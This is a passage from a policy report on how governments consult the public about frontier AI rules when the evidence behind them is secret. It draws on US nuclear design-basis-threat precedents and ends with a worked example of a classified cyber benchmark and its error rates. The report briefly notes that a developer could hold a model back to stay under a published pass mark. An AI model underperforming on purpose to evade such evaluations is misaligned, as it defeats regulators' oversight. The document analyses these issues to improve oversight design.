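| EU code, 2024–25 | Few means of checking developers' claims | Quasi-binding code | Written consultation, three drafts and meetings | About two to four weeks per draft | 427 at first, then 354 and 336 on two drafts | Drafters explained some changes |
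| US reporting proposal, 2024 | BIS had already surveyed developers | BIS can make binding rules | Proposed rule | 32 days | Developers and advocacy groups, among others | None; BIS did not finalise the rule |
| US pre-release review, 2026 | Classified tests and access to unreleased models | Voluntary framework under a presidential order | Private briefing of some developers | None for the public | None from the public | None |

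Only the two American cases involve officials who already had a lot of private information, so the evidence about well-informed governments comes from one country. Britain would be the most useful comparison, but its government hasn't proposed frontier AI rules since its testers became well informed.

The 2024 American proposal fits the hypothesis quite well. BIS had already surveyed developers, so it did not need to ask whether companies were training very large models, and it asked about practical details of the reports instead. The 2026 review fits less well, because the hypothesis predicts narrower questions and officials asked the public none, even on matters that testing models could not settle.

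Among the governments with less technical capacity, the EU is the clearest example of one consulting to get facts, because its drafters relied on developers for basic information. California's experts also learned some facts from comments. Britain and Australia asked for facts too, but many of their questions were about values or the design of the law, and officials would have needed to ask those however good their tests were.

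Response counts don't help test the hypothesis. Britain received about seven times as many responses as California's experts, but its consultation covered AI across the whole economy, while California's report concerned frontier models. Copyright also drew many creative organisations into the British consultation, some of which sent identical or very similar letters. There is no clear pattern in the time allowed for responses either. China and BIS both gave people about a month, although BIS probably knew far more about the models it wanted to regulate.

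### A wider comparison

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work. One of the assessment's 130 yes-or-no indicators records whether a country has consulted the public on AI policy or legislation since 2024. Another records whether officials have published a summary of comments or explained how they handled them.

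The index groups these with indicators on risk warnings, AI education and complaints channels, and gives each country one of five grades for the group. Nearly 40% of the 24 countries, or nine, received one of the top two grades. Any country that both consulted and explained its response would get at least the second-highest grade, so by the index's measure at most nine countries did both. The true number may be lower, because a country can also get that grade by holding a consultation and having somewhere to complain about AI, even if officials never answer a comment.

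Fewer than 40% of the countries also received a top grade for testing models, for example by having people try to make them misbehave. The totals are similar, but different countries may have done well on each. Even if the same countries did well on both, the reason might only be that rich countries can afford both testers and consultation teams. The index also can't show whether a government asked narrow or broad questions, since a consultation with one question counts the same as one with fifty.

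The index counts missing evidence as a "no", which favours governments with good websites. This matters less for consultation than for testing, because a reply to the public only counts as a reply if the public can see it, whereas a classified testing programme can be excellent and still score badly.

### Other explanations

Legal duties explain some of the differences better than capacity does. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on for its 2024 proposal, requires at least 30 days for comment on a regulation. The export-control exemption let BIS issue its later AI chip rules before taking comments. BIS is unlikely to have gained or lost much technical capacity in the four months between the proposal and the first of those rules. The approaching change of president also gave BIS a reason to hurry in January 2025, but it could issue the rule before taking comments only because the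 law allowed it.

Openness also depends on which agency leads the work. The NSA makes the final determination under the US review, and an intelligence agency is used to keeping its methods secret whatever the subject. UK AISI is now far more open about its findings than CAISI, although both work on similar dangers and depend on voluntary access to models. Technical capacity is unlikely to explain that difference.

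Political events set the timetable in several places. A veto led to California's expert report, and an election ended the American reporting proposal. Australia's government changed its mind about new AI laws after consulting on them. Australia's case shows why the rule that follows a consultation is an unreliable measure of how well it was run, since officials can read every comment carefully and still fail to persuade the rest of their government.

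Another possible explanation is the split between testers and rule writers, which New York is now repeating with DIGIT and its university centre. If test results don't reach the officials drafting a consultation, they will ask the same questions as officials in a government with no testers. The hypothesis could then be true of individual officials but not of governments.

Eight cases can't separate these explanations. Even if we count only two values for each of five factors (technical capacity, a legal duty to consult, a security agency in charge, political pressure, and a split between testers and rule writers), there are 32 possible combinations, and the table can cover at most eight. The American review combines high capacity with a security agency and no clear duty to consult, so any one of the three might explain its secrecy. The cases also aren't independent, since New York, for example,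 took its thresholds from California.

A better test would follow one regulator as it gained capacity while its legal duties stayed the same. The AI Office and DIGIT are the best candidates. Researchers could sort the questions in each consultation into those about what models can do, what a rule would cost and how much risk people will accept. If the hypothesis is right, the AI Office should ask fewer questions about model capabilities when it reviews the code in 2027 than the code's drafters asked in 2024. It should still ask about costs and acceptable risk, because it can't answer those questions by using its new powers to test models.

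## How can outsiders comment on evidence they may not see?

Outsiders can comment usefully on secret evidence if officials tell them what the evidence covers, where the threshold lies and how often the tests go wrong. Officials can also show the evidence to people with security clearance, let researchers analyse it under supervision, release it later, or take comments once a rule is in force and revise the rule by a fixed date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried several of these options, with mixed results.

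American nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against an attack of a certain kind and size, known as the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines this threat, and a full description would reveal to terrorists how many attackers they would need. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) placed the NRC in the 98th percentile of US agencies as a case study for AI regulation, but did not compare how agencies handle secrets.

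### Public thresholds with secret tests

Officials can publish a threshold but keep secret how they test against it, as they did in the encryption rules that De Mooy cites. Suppose a rule requires a licence to export any product with a key longer than 64 bits. A company can argue that 64 is too low because foreign rivals already sell stronger products, but it can't check officials' reasons for choosing 64. The threshold can also go out of date, since faster computers can break longer keys.

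For frontier AI, De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their model. Classified tests would then determine how dangerous the model is. She wants developers to know before a training run ends whether to expect a review, which favours computing power, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But she warns that companies can get around a computing limit, for instance by adding abilities with cheap further training. She would therefore check for major changes after training and let officials update the criteria.

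In November 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a new threat rule that described the threshold in general terms, and it took comments until 22 February 2006. It received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The public text described attackers who might carry automatic weapons, have help from an employee, arrive in several groups, use a vehicle bomb on land or water, and be willing to die. The NRC kept the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bomb in protected documents.

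Some commenters wanted nuclear plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that government reports differed on whether those hijackings were one attack or four, and that it had considered both views in a statistical analysis. The commenters never learned the NRC's number, so they couldn't tell whether it was close to 19.

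Other commenters needed no secret information to find a flaw in the wording. The draft described attackers able to operate as "one or more teams", so a plant could arguably comply by preparing for a single team. The NRC denied that the phrase was ambiguous, but rewrote it to require a defence against both a single group and several.

The NRC listed only one change to the rule as a result of comments, an explicit mention of cyberattacks, which one commenter had requested. Congress had also told the NRC to consider cyber threats, and plants had been under orders to address them since 2002, so the change probably made little practical difference.

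A public threshold can fail by becoming so general that the real requirements are all in the secret documents. The NRC's old rule covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones. The new rule says only "including", which removes the upper limit from the public text. The NRC can now add weapons to the protected documents without a new comment period, as long as they fit the general wording.

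Several commenters called this secret rulemaking. Companies also objected that the NRC could, without consulting them, change what they had to prepare for. The NRC answered that the protected documents were only guidance and had no legal force. This is formally correct, but the operator of a plant that must be defended against "suitable weapons" has to read the guidance to learn which weapons the NRC means.

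The advocacy group Public Citizen and others challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), all three judges agreed that the NRC had not improperly withheld protected information. The Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the NRC to keep such information from the public. The court distinguished the case from earlier ones in which agencies had relied on undisclosed general factual information.

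A regulator with a classified AI benchmark could cite this decision to justify withholding the test items. It would probably have a weaker case for withholding an evaluation that was secret only because officials had promised a developer confidentiality, unless a statute also protected it.

### Unclassified summaries

If the government publishes a summary of its evidence, outsiders can check whether its conclusion follows from its stated reasons and agrees with public research, but they can't check the data. They also depend on whoever decides what to leave out of the summary.

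In the nuclear case, one summary conflicted with public evidence. The NRC did not require plants to defend against attacks by aircraft. It explained that other federal agencies would prevent most such attacks. It also said its unpublished engineering studies of a few plants had confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity.

Two of the three judges accepted this. Judge Sidney Thomas dissented because every study in the public record, including some that the NRC had commissioned, found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet. In one, Argonne National Laboratory warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The secret studies may still have been right, since the NRC carried them out after ordering new protective measures. But commenters could only point out that the secret and public findings disagreed.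 They would have had something to assess if the NRC had published a summary explaining the disagreement, for example by stating how much difference the new measures made.

A good summary of the American review process for frontier models would answer De Mooy's five questions: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn and when. On the last question, she wants annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. She also wants an unclassified report to Congress and, whenever a review leads to a restriction, prompt public notice that gives the reason.

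Figures like these would help commenters only if officials recorded decisions consistently. De Mooy suggests a short list of possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. If 12 of 15 reviews ended in release with conditions, for instance, a commenter could use that figure to ask why so few models were released without conditions, while an attacker would get almost no help from it.

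The NRC already publishes part of its record in this way. It stages mock attacks on power plants, and a 2005 law requires it to send Congress both a classified and an unclassified report on the results each year. Members of Congress who read both can object if the public version leaves out bad news. Under De Mooy's proposal, officials who failed to publish a report on the AI review would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless legislators renewed it.

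### Reviewers with security clearance

A reviewer with security clearance can examine the tests directly and tell everyone else whether they are sound. The public has to trust the reviewer, so it matters who the reviewer is and what the government lets that person publish.

The NRC shared its draft threat details with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, before the first comment deadline. It also shared them with New Jersey and Illinois, but not with the general public. The agency said the trade group needed the details to help plants prepare, and that the agency had received no secret comments on the rule. Even so, the trade group knew what the rule's general wording meant when it wrote its public comments, and a citizens' group had to guess.

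The NRC's earlier revision of the threat, in 2003, showed a more serious problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO reported that the NRC's threat analysts showed a draft to the industry, which objected that some of the listed weapons would cost too much to defend against or were the military's responsibility. The analysts then dropped certain weapons. NRC officials said they had done so after further analysis of the intelligence, but GAO thought the process made it look as if the industry had decided what was reasonable. The commissioners who run the NRC also left out two weapons that the analysts believed terrorists could plausibly use, and they had no explicit criteria for doing so.

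GAO's auditors had the access to find this out, and they wrote a classified report with the details and a public one without them. The public report doesn't name the weapons, but it shows that the list changed after companies complained. The NRC later separated the two jobs. According to a GAO follow-up, the NRC's threat analysts now make an initial assessment before they seek the industry's views, and a different branch evaluates those views first.

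Cleared review worked in one case and looked like information capture in the other. GAO had no stake in the list of weapons and published its findings, whereas the industry had a large stake and spoke to the analysts in private. But GAO's public report appeared on 4 April 2006, about six weeks after the comment period on the new rule closed, so commenters could not use it.

Officials who have read the evidence can also disagree in public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) records that four commissioners approved the threat rule and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved of part of it. Outsiders can learn from a split vote that not everyone with access to the evidence was convinced by the policy. The American review of frontier models has no equivalent, because one official makes the final determination.

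The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside reviewers for that process. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the director's role, because other officials share the work of setting the standard. The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. Government agencies would still make the decisions.

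These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They are much less independent of the government. The Pentagon would appoint them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The federation treats the centres' existing work with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. It does help with speed, but a centre that depends on those agencies for future contracts may hesitate to call their benchmark poor.

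The proposal would help public commenters most if each centre also published an unclassified opinion. Officials could reduce the remaining doubt by granting security clearances to a few reviewers nominated by civil society groups. That would take time, and the reviewers might be unable to tell their own organisations why they had changed their minds.

### Controlled access to data

Researchers can sometimes work with secret data without taking a copy. A government might let them use the data in a secure room, or let them submit a program that officials run on the test records, returning only the totals. The researchers could then find errors that a summary would hide. They would also avoid the problem in *Eisai*, where companies couldn't rerun the cost model.

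The main danger is that answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a classified test has 40 tasks. A researcher asks how many a model solved and learns that the answer is 22. She then asks for the total without the one task that involves breaking into a water pump system and learns that it is 21. She now knows that the model can do that task, although officials gave her only totals. Officials can prevent this by refusing to report on very small groups of tasks, limiting the number of questions or adding small random errors to the answers, but each measure also makes honest research harder.

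Access can also fail if officials choose only friendly researchers. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models under the American arrangements, and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Early access is meant to help defend important systems, so these criteria would presumably favour organisations that do that work. NIST would need a separate category for universities that want to check the government's conclusions.

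### Delayed release

Some information needs to stay secret for only a few months. If a test found a flaw in widely used software, officials could publish the result once the software company had fixed it. They could also release old test items after replacing them. Outsiders could then rerun the tests and check whether officials had described them fairly.

Releasing evidence later does not help the current consultation unless officials reopen it. If comments close in March and officials release the results in June, a researcher who finds a serious error in them has no formal way to put the correction on record. Officials can also keep extending the delay, so it is better to set a release date in advance and require written reasons for missing it.

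For a separate rule on security at power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held an extra public meeting in March 2007 to explain its proposal and obtain "more informed comments". In April 2008 it asked for further comment on two provisions after deciding to add detail to them. An AI regulator could likewise reopen a consultation when it released test results, and limit the new round to the provisions that depended on those results.

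### Comment after the rule, with a fixed review date

An agency that faces an urgent danger can issue a rule first and take comments later. People can then comment on effects they have seen, which is useful when the evidence behind the rule is secret. A data centre operator may not know why the government ordered a security measure, but after six months it can report what the measure costs and how often it blocks legitimate customers.

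The nuclear threat rule began as an order that the NRC issued in April 2003 without a public comment period. Public Citizen and a California community group sued, arguing that this was unlawful, and the case ended when the NRC agreed to make a rule through the normal process. It published the proposed rule two and a half years after the order.

By then, comments could change very little. Anyone who thought the NRC had assumed too small or too large a threat was asking it to reopen a question it had already settled. Plants had been required to put their new defences in place by October 2004, and the industry estimated it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks. The NRC said the proposed rule would not require existing plants to change their security plans further.

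The US government similarly issued security directives to pipeline companies in 2021 without seeking comment first, and proposed a rule later.

American agencies often never finalise their interim rules, so a fixed review date would help only if missing it had a consequence. For example, an emergency rule for frontier models could expire after 12 months unless the agency had answered the comments and adopted it again. But the agency may readopt the same text with only a few lines of reply, or let a necessary rule lapse because it is short of staff.

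### Tools for questioning the record

Even the public part of a rulemaking record may run to thousands of pages. Caputo suggests AI tools that would let the public, Congress and the courts query the record directly and find the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on. He thinks current technology could support this, with testing and legal safeguards. Where agencies use AI, he would add to the record a file describing each system's purpose, tests and versions. Commenters could then see, for instance, which model had summarised their letters.

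*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for AI laws and policies. It answers users' questions with links to exact passages in a particular version of a document. In a test of 360 questions, the tool found 83.0% of the relevant passages on average, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. On a different benchmark, where it didn't have to find the right documents first, it reached 99.1%. A single consultation is closer to the second test, because the documents are already in one file. A missed passage could still matter a great deal if it contained an exception to the rule.

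Gaikwad and colleagues also watched 24 people use the tool to explore two unfamiliar AI bills. When asked what they would change, most participants raised questions about how provisions would work in practice, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it, which are good questions for a consultation. But the citations made the tool's answers seem well grounded, and participants rarely opened the cited passages to check, so a mistake in a fluent answer could end up in many comments at once.

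Such a tool can't explain evidence that is missing from the record. If officials also connected it to the secret part, people could combine its answers as the researcher combined the two totals. The safer design would cover only public documents and mark each place where officials had removed something, so users would know which conclusions they couldn't trace.

### An example: a classified cyber benchmark

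Suppose officials have a secret benchmark of 200 hacking tasks and propose that developers delay the release of any model that solves at least 120. They check the benchmark on 50 models they have already studied at length, ten of which they consider dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags four of the other 40. Officials could publish the threshold and these results while keeping every task secret.

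| What officials could publish | Comments this would make possible | What an adversary might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task categories, such as breaking into company networks or finding unknown software flaws | Security experts could name a missing kind of attack, and defenders could identify tasks they do every day | Which kinds of attack the government doesn't test for |
| Pass mark: 120 of 200 tasks, with the time a skilled person needs for a typical task | Whether the mark is too high or low, and how to treat models close to it | How far a developer must hold a model back to avoid the rule |
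| Error rates: one dangerous model in ten missed, and four harmless ones in 40 flagged | Whether the sample is large enough and the false alarms are acceptable | Roughly how often a dangerous model escapes the rule |
| Number of models covered in the past year | How many companies the rule affects and what it might cost in total | Which model was covered, if only one or two developers released anything |

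The pass mark would mean little by itself, because a model that can complete 120 easy tasks is no threat. A security expert who also knew how long the tasks typically take a skilled person could judge whether a model that met the mark would be a useful assistant or a serious attacker.

A statistician could add that chance affects the score. Suppose the tasks are like independent random draws from a much larger pool, and a model would solve 62% of that pool. The model should reach the mark of 120 out of 200 tasks, but it would fall short about a quarter of the time. She might suggest a second set of tasks for any model that scores between 110 and 130. Officials could adopt that idea without showing her any of the tasks.

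The error rates would support stronger criticism. Missing one dangerous model in ten is an observed failure rate of 10%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 44%. The benchmark might therefore miss almost half of all dangerous models. Commenters could reasonably ask officials to test more models before relying on the benchmark.

Outsiders could also work out how many harmless models would be delayed. Suppose two of the next 20 models are dangerous. At the published rates, the benchmark would on average flag 1.8 of them and 1.8 of the 18 harmless ones. About half of the delayed models would therefore be harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a delay lasts and how much damage a dangerous model could do.

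Publication would carry some risk. The categories would help a foreign intelligence service most, so officials might describe them broadly and invite suggestions for new ones. They could make the pass mark harder to exploit by telling developers only whether a model is covered, not its exact score, and by limiting repeat tests. They could publish the number of covered models once a year, as De Mooy suggests, so that nobody could match a change in the total to one company's release. The error rates seem the safest to publish, because an attacker who knows that the benchmark misses some models still doesn't know which ones or why.

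None of the four items would show whether officials had correctly identified the ten dangerous models. A cleared reviewer could study those ten and publish only how many of the classifications it disagreed with. If it disagreed with four, the published error rates would be unreliable, and commenters could ask officials to repeat the validation before using the benchmark to delay anyone's release.
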